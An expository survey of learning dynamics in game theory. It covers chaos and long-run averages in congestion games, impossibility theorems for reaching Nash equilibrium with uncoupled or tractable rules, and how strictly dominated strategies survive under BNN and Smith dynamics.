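These studies also provide almost no evidence about dominated strategies, because large random games rarely contain a strategy dominated by another pure strategy. A given pure strategy beats another against all n opposing strategies with probability 1/2^n. With 20 strategies per player, the chance that a given player has a strategy dominated in this way is below 0.04%.

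### What remains predictable

Chaos prevents long-range forecasts of the state, but some averages remain predictable. In the congestion game, each exponential weights update changes ln(x/(1 − x)) by δ(p − x). Because this logarithm stays bounded, its changes average to zero over time, as in the closed loops of standard rock-paper-scissors. The long-run average share playing A is therefore p, whether the population converges, cycles or is chaotic. At a step of 13, for example, the share alternates between 2.7% and 87.3%, which average 45%.

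But average cost does not equal equilibrium cost. In the version with two routes, Bielawski and colleagues measure the total cost to all users, which works out as

N² · [p(1 − p) + (x − p)²].

Any movement away from p raises this cost. In the cycle at a step of 13, the average cost is about 72% above the equilibrium cost. Each route is crowded when most people choose it, so the typical user's cost is also 72% higher than that of someone who always takes the same route. Chaos does not always leave players worse off, however. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) points out that in Sato, Akiyama and Farmer's zero-sum game, players earn their equilibrium payoffs on average even when their paths are chaotic.

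Bielawski and colleagues use natural invariant measures to calculate other averages. Such a measure gives the fraction of time the population spends in each range of states in the long run, and it is the same for typical starting points throughout a region. It determines the long-run average of any quantity that depends continuously on the state, including cost.

This approach also shows that a system can be Li-Yorke chaotic even when its typical behaviour is regular. If p is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and the step is large enough, almost every starting point leads to a cycle of n states. With p = 0.45, or 9/20, that cycle has 20 states. Yet the same system is Li-Yorke chaotic at large steps, by Falniowski and Mertikopoulos's theorem.

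Even the long-run averages may depend on where the population starts. Bielawski and colleagues found that, with a step of 26 and p = 0.3868, some starting points lead to a cycle of four states and others to a cycle of six. Their simulations also indicate that two separate chaotic regions can coexist at a step between 27 and 27.01. The average share playing A is p in every case, but average costs can differ, so forecasting cost requires knowing which region the population started in. These results cover one game with two strategies. In larger games the measures can be much more complicated, and computing them efficiently is an open problem.

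## Can any learning rule reach Nash equilibrium in every game?

In some classes of games, simple dynamics always lead to a Nash equilibrium. No known rule does this in every game with a reasonable amount of time, memory and computation, and several theorems show that whole families of rules cannot do it at all.

### Games in which play converges

Sandholm (2010) lists four classes of population games in which play converges from all or almost all starting points. The table adds a class of two-player games and gives the main dynamics the proofs cover.

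| Class | Defining feature | Dynamics that converge |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | One function of the state captures all incentives | Best response, BNN and Smith; replicator from interior states |
| Contractive, or stable | Switching helps the strategies that agents leave at least as much as those they join | Best response, BNN and Smith; replicator from interior states if the condition is strict |
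| Supermodular | Higher choices by others make higher choices more attractive | Best response with random errors, to an approximate equilibrium |
| Dominance-solvable | Repeated deletion of dominated strategies leaves only one | Best response; replicator and other monotone dynamics from interior states |
| Two-player, 2 by n | One player has only two strategies | Fictitious play, on average |

A potential game has a function P of the population state like the one in Hofbauer and Swinkels's game with e set to zero: the gain from switching from i to j, F_j − F_i, equals the rate at which P rises as agents move from i to j. Agents make this move at rate x_i ρ_ij, so

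dP/dt = Σ_i Σ_j x_i ρ_ij (F_j − F_i).

If agents switch only to strategies that pay more than their current one, no term in the sum is negative and P cannot fall. Under the BNN dynamic, agents sometimes switch to a strategy that pays less than their own, but the total still cannot be negative. Putting each protocol into the formula gives:

- Replicator: dP/dt = Σ_i x_i (F_i − F̄)²
- Best response: dP/dt = the highest payoff − F̄
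- BNN: dP/dt = Σ_i max(0, F_i − F̄)²
- Smith: dP/dt = Σ_i Σ_j x_i max(0, F_j − F_i)²

P is continuous on a closed and bounded set of states, so it cannot rise without bound, and the population approaches states where dP/dt is zero. These are exactly the Nash equilibria, except that the replicator dynamic has other rest points, which only an interior starting point rules out.

Potential functions date back to work by Beckmann and colleagues in 1956, according to the section *Potential Games* of Sandholm's survey. The two-route congestion game is another potential game, and its potential function, P = px − x²/2, is highest at the equilibrium x = p. The argument depends on continuous time. In the chaotic case of pairwise imitation with a step of 13, the first update overshoots so far that P falls from 0.090 to 0.068.

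Convergence doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose strategy A has a payoff of x, the share of the population using it, and strategy B has a payoff of 2(1 − x). If more than two thirds of the population starts with A, everyone ends up using A and getting 1, although everyone would get 2 if they all used B.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, studied games in which switching tends to defeat its own purpose. For any two population states x and y, these games satisfy

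Σ_i (y_i − x_i)(F_i(y) − F_i(x)) ≤ 0.

In rock-paper-scissors with wins worth a and losses worth −b, the left-hand side is −(a − b)/2 times the sum of the squared changes in shares. The good and standard versions are therefore contractive, but the bad version is not.

To see what this implies for the replicator dynamic, let p be a Nash equilibrium and consider the product of the shares x_i, each raised to the power p_i. The growth rate of this product is

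Σ_i p_i F_i(x) − F̄(x) = Σ_i (p_i − x_i) F_i(x).

Because the game is contractive, the right-hand side is at least Σ_i (p_i − x_i) F_i(p). This sum cannot be negative, since no strategy earns more at p than those in use there, so the product never falls. If the contractive condition is strict, the product keeps rising until the population reaches p.

The best response, BNN and Smith dynamics converge even in borderline cases such as standard rock-paper-scissors, where the replicator dynamic keeps cycling. Hofbauer and Sandholm's proof requires both a tendency to move towards better strategies and integrable switching rates. Integrability roughly means that strategy i's payoff affects switching to j as much as j's payoff affects switching to i. Without this symmetry, the learning rule itself can make the population cycle.

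The BNN and Smith dynamics eliminate dominated strategies in potential and contractive games, because they converge to Nash equilibrium in those games and a population at Nash equilibrium uses no dominated strategies. They don't eliminate dominated strategies in every game.

Supermodular games have ordered strategies, such as levels of effort. If everyone works harder when others do, a population that starts with more effort than another continues to have more, which rules out stable cycles. In dominance-solvable games, convergence follows from the elimination theorems, so it holds only for the dynamics and kinds of domination those theorems cover.

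The result for 2 by n games is weaker. Biggar and Papadimitriou explain that Berger proved that almost every path of fictitious play reaches either a pure equilibrium or a cycle of four outcomes. In the cycle, only the average converges.

### Players who know only their own payoffs

Many games belong to none of these classes. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that a lack of information is enough to prevent a general rule from working. They call a dynamic uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions.

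The replicator dynamic, the best response dynamic and fictitious play are all uncoupled. The theorem doesn't assume that players try to earn more, so it also covers rules that would make no sense as models of selection. A rule that moves every player straight towards the equilibrium converges trivially, but it is coupled because calculating the equilibrium requires everyone's payoffs.

The proof uses games close to Jordan's. Each of three players chooses heads or tails and wants to differ from the next player, where player 1 follows player 3. Swapping the names of heads and tails for player 2 gives the version described earlier. Player i earns a_i, a number close to 1, for choosing heads against tails, 1 for choosing tails against heads, and 0 for a match.

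Let x_i be the probability that player i chooses heads. Player 3 is indifferent between heads and tails if a_3(1 − x_1) = x_1, so in equilibrium

x_1 = a_3 / (1 + a_3).

Player 1's equilibrium probability depends on player 3's payoffs and not on player 1's own. When every a_i is 1, all three players choose heads half the time. The proof that no smooth uncoupled rule can converge in every game of this family runs as follows:

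1. Suppose player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.52 and the others with probability 0.5. If a_3 were 0.52/0.48, or about 1.083, this would be the equilibrium, so a convergent rule would leave player 1 where they are.
2. Player 1 has the same payoff function whether a_3 is 1.083 or 1. An uncoupled rule therefore leaves player 1 at 0.52 in the original game too, although the equilibrium probability there is 0.5.
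3. The same is true of any probability close to 0.5, and of the other two players. Nobody corrects their own deviation while the others are at 0.5.
4. Now take the matrix that gives the effect of each player's small deviation on each player's speed of adjustment. Its diagonal entries are all zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. For nearby paths to approach the equilibrium at an exponential rate, every eigenvalue would need a negative real part, and their sum would be negative.

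Under the replicator dynamic, for example, player 1's probability changes at the rate

dx_1/dt = x_1(1 − x_1)(1 − 2x_2).

Near the equilibrium, each player's strategy changes at a rate of about −1/2 times the next player's deviation. The eigenvalues are −0.5 and 0.25 ± 0.43i, so a typical small deviation spirals outwards and grows at a rate of 0.25.

Hart and Mas-Colell's argument works even if the rule only has to handle games arbitrarily close to the original one. They give a similar proof for two players who choose points on a disc, so the result doesn't depend on having three players or finitely many strategies.

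The theorem applies to smooth, deterministic rules that use only the players' current strategies and payoff functions, and it requires exponential convergence near the equilibrium. It doesn't rule out convergence in particular classes of games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that knowing the class may reveal the other player's payoffs, which in a two-player zero-sum game are the negative of one's own.

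The simple rules whose average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria are also uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore suggest, half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law" that either the equilibrium concept or the dynamic must involve some coordination.

The restriction matters only if players or populations have separate payoff functions. It excludes no dynamics in a single population, where everyone shares one payoff function. The evidence against convergence in that case comes from games, such as Hofbauer and Swinkels's, that were built to keep particular classes of dynamics from converging.

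### Rules that track how payoffs are changing

Learning rules may also let players track other quantities, such as the trend in their payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma call such rules higher-order in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025). Shamma and Arslan showed in 2005 that, with anticipation, play can converge to Nash equilibrium in Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample.

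Suppose the three players in the game above follow the replicator dynamic, but respond to the payoffs they would expect in two units of time if current trends continued. If they can estimate the trends quickly and accurately, small deviations shrink at a rate of 0.25 instead of growing at that rate. The rule is still uncoupled, because each player uses only their own payoffs.

Toonsi and Shamma studied finite games with a completely mixed equilibrium, in which every player uses all their actions. They proved that if the equilibrium is isolated and satisfies a regularity condition, some higher-order uncoupled rule converges to it, though convergence is guaranteed only from nearby starting points. The rule may differ from game to game. They also constructed pairs of games for which no such rule converges to the completely mixed equilibrium in both, so no single rule of this kind works in every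 game.

Some of these rules are also implausible as descriptions of learning. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, found that rules that follow the payoff gradient can reach the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game only if they have internal variables that are unstable on their own. A player using such a rule may fail to settle on a best response even if payoffs stop changing.

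### Finding an equilibrium by chance

Players can also get around the impossibility result by trying actions at random until they reach an equilibrium. Knowing when to stop is difficult, because nobody can recognise an equilibrium without knowing everyone's payoffs. Foster and Young pioneered uncoupled rules that use randomness and memory to deal with this. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, then worked out how much memory such rules need.

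If a game has a pure equilibrium, remembering the last two rounds is enough. Each player follows two instructions:

- If everyone played the same actions in both rounds, and your action is a best response to the others, play it again.
- Otherwise, choose an action at random.

When a combination of actions is repeated, each player checks whether a different action would do better. Any player who could do better chooses at random, which sooner or later breaks the repetition. If nobody could, the players are at an equilibrium and stay there. From any situation, they have a positive chance of reaching an equilibrium this way within three rounds, so they eventually reach one with probability one.

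Remembering only one round is enough for two-player games in which each action has a unique best response, but not for every game. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when there are many players relative to the number of actions each has, a simple rule still reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one.

The two-round rule can take a very long time. With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, players choosing at random have a 1 in 1,024 chance of playing the equilibrium in any given round. They have to play it twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average. With 20 players, it takes about a trillion.

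Mixed equilibria require longer memories. In Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, players look for a repeated block of K rounds and treat the frequency of each action in the block as a mixed strategy. If each player's frequencies are close enough to a best response, the players keep repeating the block. Otherwise, they go back to random play.

For two players with three actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, blocks of 120 rounds are long enough to guarantee an equilibrium in which neither player could gain more than 0.1 by switching. Players must then remember 240 rounds. The chance that 120 rounds of random play exactly repeat the previous 120 is about 1 in 10^114, so the guarantee of eventual convergence has no practical value here.

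The average frequencies converge under this rule, but the players keep repeating a fixed sequence. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if a stationary uncoupled rule recalls only a fixed number of past rounds, it cannot make the players' actual probabilities in each round converge in every game. For those probabilities to converge, the players also need to store the mix they have found and the fact that the search is over. Even then, a stationary rule with finite memory guarantees only an approximate equilibrium.

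These rules ignore payoffs during most of the search, so they don't support the idea that selection leads to equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell show that if players merely refuse to use whichever action is currently worst, play can fail to converge. In Jordan's game, each player has only two actions, so refusing the worst one means playing the best response, and best-response play doesn't converge to the equilibrium.

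### A game with a loop of equilibria

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that rules be uncoupled. Its theorem covers any deterministic rule, in continuous or discrete time, whose next state depends continuously on the current state alone. The rule may use every player's payoffs and need not favour better strategies, but every Nash equilibrium must be a fixed point.

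They call such a rule Nash convergent if some continuous function V of the state meets two conditions:

- V falls at all times when the state is not a Nash equilibrium.
- V has the same value at all equilibria that belong to the same connected set.

The second condition matters only if equilibria are not isolated. The counterexample is a two-player game introduced by Kohlberg and Mertens in 1986, with the row player's payoff first:

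| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six pure outcomes, written as (row, column), are equilibria: (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,1). Neighbouring outcomes on this list differ in only one player's choice, and that player gets the same payoff from either choice. Every mixture of the two choices is also an equilibrium. The last outcome connects to the first in the same way, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

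Milionis and colleagues use a tool called the Conley index to prove that no rule can draw the whole set of states into this loop while V keeps falling. A simpler way to see why is to picture a film stretched across the loop, like soap across a wire ring. The film fits inside the set of states because the set has no holes.

If V existed, the rule would eventually carry every state into a thin tube around the loop. The loop wouldn't move, because it consists of equilibria. The film would move and stretch but couldn't tear, because the rule is continuous. It would end up inside the tube with its edge still running around the loop. This is impossible because no film inside the tube can span the hole in the middle, so V cannot exist.

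The theorem proved by Milionis and colleagues is weaker than their summary of it, which says that play must fail to reach equilibrium from certain starting points. One of their own examples shows the difference. The rim of a disc consists of equilibria, and every point inside moves straight up until it reaches the rim. Every path converges to an equilibrium, but V can't exist. A path that starts just above the bottom of the rim crosses the disc and ends near the top, so V would have to fall substantially between two points where it has almost the same value.

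*Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) confirms that some rules converge in this ordinary sense in the Kohlberg-Mertens game too. The theorem excludes convergence that withstands small errors. In the disc, tiny disturbances could move the players along the rim from top to bottom, and another could send them across the disc again. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, compares such disturbances to an adversary manipulating a computer's rounding errors to make play appear to cycle.

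The game is also degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain exact ties that almost any small change would break. Almost all games are non-degenerate and have a finite, odd number of separate equilibria.

Milionis and colleagues extended the theorem to approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, their method works for ε up to about 0.09. The extended result also covers games close to the original, including non-degenerate ones, so the exceptions are no longer negligible. But it requires the rule to leave play unchanged at every approximate equilibrium, even though players there may still gain slightly by switching.

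### Rules that exist but are hard to compute

For non-degenerate games, Milionis and colleagues found a rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium. It selects one equilibrium and moves straight towards it, at a speed proportional to how much the players could gain by switching strategies. The speed is zero at every equilibrium, as the theorem requires, and the squared distance from the chosen equilibrium serves as V.

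This rule doesn't explain how players could find an equilibrium, because someone has to find one before the rule can start. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether a convergent rule can be locally tractable. A rule is locally tractable if an algorithm can calculate its next step from any state in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game's description. The BNN dynamic is locally tractable but cycles in some games. No known convergent rule has been shown to be locally tractable.

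The results involve six classes of computational problem:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time.
- RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, if it may sometimes miss a "yes" but never gives a false one.
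- PPAD contains the search problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium.
- PLS contains the search problems that reduce to finding a local optimum, a point that no small step improves.
- CLS contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS.

Biggar and colleagues proved that three kinds of convergent learning rule can be locally tractable only if certain complexity classes are equal, which computer scientists consider unlikely.

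| Kind of rule | What local tractability would imply |
|---|---|
| Moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium | P = PPAD |
| Divides the states into regions with their own equilibria | NP = RP |
| Comes with a function V that is also easy to compute | CLS = PPAD |

If a rule moves straight towards one equilibrium, a single step gives a line that contains it. Biggar and colleagues showed how to find any equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. So if we could compute the step in polynomial time, we could also find a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, and finding one is as hard as any problem in PPAD.

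The second kind of rule sends different regions towards different equilibria and blends the directions where regions meet. If the game has only one equilibrium, every state moves straight towards it. If it has several, the direction at a randomly chosen state almost never points exactly at one, because of the blending. One could therefore determine whether the game has more than one equilibrium by checking the direction at a random state. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

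In the third case, finding an equilibrium becomes a local search in which each step improves V until no step can. Finding a Nash equilibrium would then be in PLS as well as PPAD, and all of PPAD would be contained in CLS.

These results don't rule out a locally tractable rule that converges without an easily computed V. Biggar and colleagues' Impossibility Conjecture is that if a locally tractable Nash-convergent rule existed for every non-degenerate game, P would equal PPAD. The conjecture doesn't follow from the difficulty of finding equilibria, because a rule whose steps are easy to compute might need exponentially many steps.

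The proofs for the three kinds of rule treat the rule as a black box, using only its next step at chosen states. Biggar and colleagues argue that this method probably can't prove the full conjecture. They imagine a prover who has polynomial time to question an adversary about a supposedly convergent rule. The adversary answers every question with a tiny step of the BNN dynamic, which the prover could have calculated alone.

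Unless P equals PPAD, in some games these answers don't lead the prover even to an approximate equilibrium. Afterwards, the adversary can still construct a convergent rule that agrees with every answer. This rule takes the BNN steps in tiny regions around the states the prover asked about and moves toward a fixed equilibrium everywhere else. Biggar and colleagues consider the conjecture very plausible but left it unproved.

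## How can a strategy that always earns less survive?

A strategy can survive even though another always earns more, if payoffs keep changing and agents switch to any strategy that beats their current one. Mertikopoulos and Viossat give a small game that makes this easy to see. A population faces an outside opponent who alternates between two actions, L and R, spending one unit of time on each:

| | Against L | Against R |
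|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Strategy 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Pure strategy 2 strictly dominates strategy 3 by a margin of d = 0.1. Mertikopoulos and Viossat designed the game for copying rules, but the game is simplest under the Smith dynamic, where agents consider a random strategy and switch to it at a rate equal to the payoff they would gain.

While the opponent plays R, users of strategy 1 earn nothing. They move to strategy 2 at rate 1 and to strategy 3 at rate 0.9, so 47% of those who leave end up with the dominated strategy. Users of strategy 3 also move on to strategy 2, but only at rate 0.1, because they have so little to gain. When the opponent goes back to L, strategies 2 and 3 both lose users to strategy 1, and the next spell of R fills them both up again. From any starting state, the population approaches the following cycle:

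| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a spell of L | 68.1% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| End of a spell of R | 10.2% | 54.4% | 35.4% |

If the opponent played R forever, strategy 1 would run out of users who could switch to strategy 3, and strategy 3 would die out at a rate of about 0.1. The replicator dynamic eliminates strategy 3 even if the opponent keeps alternating.

Here an outside opponent changes the payoffs. Without one, the first place to look for a surviving dominated strategy is in games where play cycles.

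### The first example

*Irrational Behavior in the Brown–von Neumann–Nash Dynamics* (Berger and Hofbauer, 2004; journal version 2006) contains the first example of a game in which a strategy survives even though a pure strategy dominates it. In the earlier examples by Dekel and Scotchmer and by Hofbauer and Weibull, only a mixed strategy dominated the surviving strategy.

One example uses the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamic. This dynamic seemed likely to eliminate dominated strategies because any strategy in use that earns less than the population average loses share, as it does under the replicator and best response dynamics. The game is bad rock-paper-scissors, in which a win earns 1 and a loss earns −3, with an added copy of Paper that always earns slightly less than Paper. In simulations, the copy stayed in use throughout the population's cycle for disadvantages up to about 0.47.

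Hofbauer and Sandholm turned this fairly informal argument into a full proof and extended it to two families of dynamics. In one, which includes the BNN dynamic, agents switch to strategies that earn more than the population average, and in the other, which includes the Smith dynamic, they switch to strategies that earn more than their current one. The switching rate can be any continuous function of the payoff advantage that is zero when there is no advantage and has a positive slope as the advantage rises from zero.

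The proof starts with a game in which play cycles, then adds a twin, an exact copy of one strategy. The strategy and its twin become equally common. Lowering the twin's payoff slightly makes it strictly dominated but hardly changes the cycle, so the twin survives.

### Why twins become equally common

Hofbauer and Sandholm copied Scissors instead of Paper. As before, a win pays a, a loss costs b, and b is greater than a:

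| | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Against Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −b | a | a |
| Paper | a | 0 | −b | −b |
| Scissors | −b | a | 0 | 0 |
| Twin | −b − d | a − d | −d | −d |

First suppose d is zero, so that Twin is an exact copy of Scissors. The population is at a Nash equilibrium if a third of it plays Rock, a third plays Paper, and Scissors and Twin divide the remaining third in any proportion. These equilibria form a line segment.

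A population that starts near the segment, but not on it, moves away from it. To show this for the BNN dynamic, Berger and Hofbauer measure the distance from equilibrium by

V = ½ Σ_i max(0, F_i − F̄)²,

which is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In their game without the copy, it changes at the rate

dV/dt = Σ_i (dx_i/dt)² − K Σ_i max(0, F_i − F̄)², where K = Σ_j max(0, F_j − F̄).

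Near equilibrium, payoff differences and speeds are both small. The first term shrinks with the square of the distance and the second with its cube, so the first is larger close enough to equilibrium, where V rises and the population moves outwards. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove the same result for the game with a twin and for the Smith dynamic, using a different V but the same comparison between a square and a cube. Since the only rest points are Nash equilibria, play that starts outside the segment never settles.

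Meanwhile, the shares of Scissors and Twin converge. The two always earn the same, so agents join them at equal rates. Users also leave them at the same rate per user, which means that the more common one loses more people. In symbols,

d/dt (x_S − x_T) = −(x_S − x_T) · Σ_j ρ_Sj.

Under the BNN dynamic, the sum on the right is K, which is positive except at equilibrium. Play stays away from equilibrium, so K has a positive minimum along the path, which makes the difference between the two shares shrink exponentially.

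Under the Smith dynamic, nobody leaves Scissors or Twin while they are the best responses. Suppose a = 1 and b = 2, and the population has 20% Rock, 50% Paper, 20% Scissors and 10% Twin. Scissors and Twin both earn 0.1, more than Rock or Paper, and each gains users at a rate of 0.41. The difference between their shares stays at ten percentage points for the moment, although their ratio is already moving towards 1. The difference shrinks later, when Rock or Paper earns more and users start to leave Scissors and Twin.

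The difference goes to zero. If it instead settled at a positive level, the population would have to approach a set of states at which nobody ever leaves Scissors, so Scissors and Twin would be best responses at all of them. Their combined share would then always be rising, which is impossible for a population that keeps returning to the same states.

Berger and Hofbauer compare this to the principle of insufficient reason, which says to treat options equally if you have no reason to prefer one. The replicator dynamic has no such tendency and keeps the ratio between twins constant. Under the best response dynamic the ratio can drift, because either twin is a best response whenever the other is.

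### Making the twin feeble

Now lower Twin's payoff by d = 0.1, which makes it a feeble twin. In the state just described, Scissors earns 0.1, Twin earns 0, Paper earns −0.4 and Rock earns −0.7. Twin is the second-best strategy, and 70% of the population would gain by switching to it. The table shows how fast Scissors and Twin grow as a proportion of their current shares:

| Dynamic | Scissors (20%) | Twin (10%) |
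|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| BNN | 1.36 | 2.46 |
| Smith | 2.10 | 3.30 |

Under the replicator dynamic, Twin's share falls relative to Scissors', as it must by the ratio argument. Under the other two dynamics, nearly as many users switch to Twin as to Scissors. Twin has half as many users, so its percentage growth is higher.

This advantage disappears as Twin catches up. If Scissors and Twin each had a 15% share, Scissors would grow at 2.83 under the Smith dynamic and Twin at only 2.17. Twin's lower payoff pushes its share down, but it recovers when it becomes rare, so over a cycle it remains somewhat less common than Scissors without dying out.

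To prove this for a whole class of dynamics, Hofbauer and Sandholm use a standard result on the continuation of attractors. When d = 0, the population ends up with equal shares of Scissors and Twin, on an attractor that circles the equilibria. After some fixed time T, all paths that start outside a thin tube around the equilibrium segment stay within a narrow band around this attractor.

A small d changes the equation slightly, which moves each path only slightly over a fixed period. So if d is small enough, every path from the chosen starting states is still inside the band at time T. The band itself consists of chosen starting states, so the same argument applies to every later period of length T. The new attractor lies inside the band, where Twin always has a positive share.

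The new attractor may be much smaller than the old one. Hofbauer and Sandholm give the example

dx/dt = (ε + x²)(1 − x).

If ε is zero, a path that starts below 0 stops at 0, and the attractor is the whole interval from 0 to 1. With any positive ε, the path continues past 0 and the attractor is just the point 1. In the rock-paper-scissors game, this kind of shrinking does no harm because whatever remains is still close to the old attractor.

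Some starting states do lead to Twin's extinction. Under the BNN dynamic, a population that starts on the old equilibrium segment slides along it to the only remaining equilibrium, where nobody plays Twin. The theorem therefore covers only "most" starting states, but the set of exceptions can be made as small as we like by choosing a small enough d.

### From one sixth to one half

The old attractor circles the state where Rock and Paper each have a third of the population and Scissors and Twin each have a sixth. Any path that goes all the way around this state passes through states where Scissors and Twin together have more than a third. Scissors and Twin have equal shares on the old attractor, so Twin then has more than a sixth. If d is small enough, the population still circles close to the old path, at a speed that never falls to zero. It therefore completes infinitely many laps, and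 Twin's share rises above a sixth on each one.

The figure of one sixth comes only from the symmetry of the game. Making wins and losses differ between gestures can move the unstable equilibrium to a state where nearly everyone plays Scissors. If 80% play Scissors at that equilibrium, Twin's share repeatedly exceeds 40%. This method can raise the bound to any number below one half, but no higher, because Scissors always keeps about half of the two strategies' combined share.

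### Four conditions

This proof depends on the formulas for particular dynamics, and nobody knows exactly which rule people use. Hofbauer and Sandholm's main theorem therefore assumes only four general properties. V_i(x) denotes dx_i/dt, the rate at which strategy i's share changes.

- **Continuity:** V is Lipschitz continuous in the payoffs and the state, meaning that its change is never more than a fixed multiple of theirs.
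- **Positive correlation:** If V(x) ≠ 0, then Σ_i V_i(x) F_i(x) > 0. If payoffs stayed at their current levels, any movement of the population would raise the average payoff.
- **Nash stationarity:** If V(x) = 0, then x is a Nash equilibrium. The population doesn't rest while someone could do better.
- **Innovation:** If x is not a Nash equilibrium, x_i = 0 and i is a best response, then V_i(x) > 0. Some agents discover an unused strategy if it is the best one available.

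The theorem states that, for any dynamic with these four properties, there is a game in which a strategy survives from most starting states even though another pure strategy strictly dominates it. Surviving means that the strategy's share of the population eventually stays above some positive level.

| Dynamic | Continuity | Positive correlation | Nash stationarity | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
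| Replicator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Best response | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logit | Yes | Approximately | Approximately | Yes |
| BNN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smith | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Continuity excludes the best response dynamic. Hofbauer and Sandholm consider this natural, because only agents with extremely accurate information could follow such a rule. Nash stationarity and innovation each exclude the replicator dynamic and every other dynamic based purely on copying. But a rule can meet all four conditions if agents nearly always copy and only occasionally try a strategy from the list.

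Positive correlation makes it harder for a dominated strategy to survive, because it requires the population to move, overall, towards strategies with higher payoffs. It also excludes rules that keep every strategy in use through mutation or random error, so the dominated strategies in the theorem must survive for some other reason.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat explain how continuity and innovation together help rare strategies. If an unused strategy is the best response, innovation gives it a positive inflow, so its growth rate relative to its share of zero is infinite. By continuity, a strategy that is nearly unused and nearly the best also has an inflow that doesn't shrink to zero with its share. With a share of 0.1% and an inflow of 0.3 per unit of time, it grows at 300 times its share per unit of time. A common strategy with a slightly higher payoff cannot match that rate.

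### The hypnodisk game

Some dynamics with the four properties may converge to the equilibrium of bad rock-paper-scissors, so proving the general theorem requires a different game. Hofbauer and Sandholm built a three-strategy game, called the hypnodisk game, that makes all dynamics with the four properties cycle.

The hypnodisk game combines two simpler games. In the first, a coordination game, each strategy's payoff equals its own share of the population, F_i = x_i. Popular strategies earn more, so the population moves away from equal shares. In the second, F_i = −x_i, so popular strategies earn less and the population moves towards equal shares. The hypnodisk game has the incentives of the first game inside a circle of radius r around the state of equal shares, and those of the second outside a larger circle of radius R with the same centre. Both circles fit inside the triangle of population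 states.

In the ring between the circles, the incentives rotate gradually from one to the other. If we picture payoffs as arrows that show which direction of movement pays best, the arrows point outwards at the inner circle, turn steadily across the ring and point inwards at the outer circle. In symbols,

H(x) = cos θ · (x_1 − 1/3, x_2 − 1/3, x_3 − 1/3) + (√3/3) sin θ · (x_2 − x_3, x_3 − x_1, x_1 − x_2) + (1/3, 1/3, 1/3),

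where the angle θ is 0 up to distance r from the centre, 180° from distance R onwards, and rises evenly in between.

Take the state (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), where strategy 1 is slightly more common than the others. Its payoffs depend on where the two circles lie:

| Position of the state | θ | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the inner circle | 0° | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
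| Halfway across the ring | 90° | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Outside the outer circle | 180° | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Halfway across the ring, the incentives are those of standard rock-paper-scissors. Strategy 1 earns more when strategy 2 is common and less when strategy 3 is common, and the other two strategies follow the same pattern.

Every dynamic with the four properties ends up in the ring, unless it starts exactly at the centre. To see why, consider half the squared distance from the centre,

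D = ½ Σ_i (x_i − 1/3)².

Half the squared distance from the centre, where each share is 1/3, changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − 1/3) V_i, where V_i is the rate of change of the share x_i. The shares add up to 1, so the V_i add up to zero and the rate reduces to Σ_i x_i V_i. Inside the inner circle, the payoff F_i equals x_i, so the rate is Σ_i F_i V_i. Positive correlation makes this sum positive whenever the population moves, so the population moves outwards. Outside the outer circle, F_i equals 2/3 − x_i, so the rate is −Σ_i F_i V_i and the population moves inwards.

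Nash stationarity prevents the population from stopping before it reaches the ring, which positive correlation alone does not. The centre is the game's only Nash equilibrium, so at every other state some strategy in use earns less than the best available, and the population must keep moving, even after it reaches the ring. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem says that a path that stays in a flat ring, never stops and cannot cross itself must approach a closed loop.

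### Survival without equal treatment

The next step adds strategy 4, a twin of strategy 3 that always earns the same payoff. All payoffs now depend on x_1, x_2 and the total x_3 + x_4. The state space gains a dimension, which turns the equilibrium into a line segment, the circles into cylinders around it, and the ring into the region between the cylinders. Hofbauer and Sandholm state that the population still ends up in this region, and Mertikopoulos and Viossat later proved this formally.

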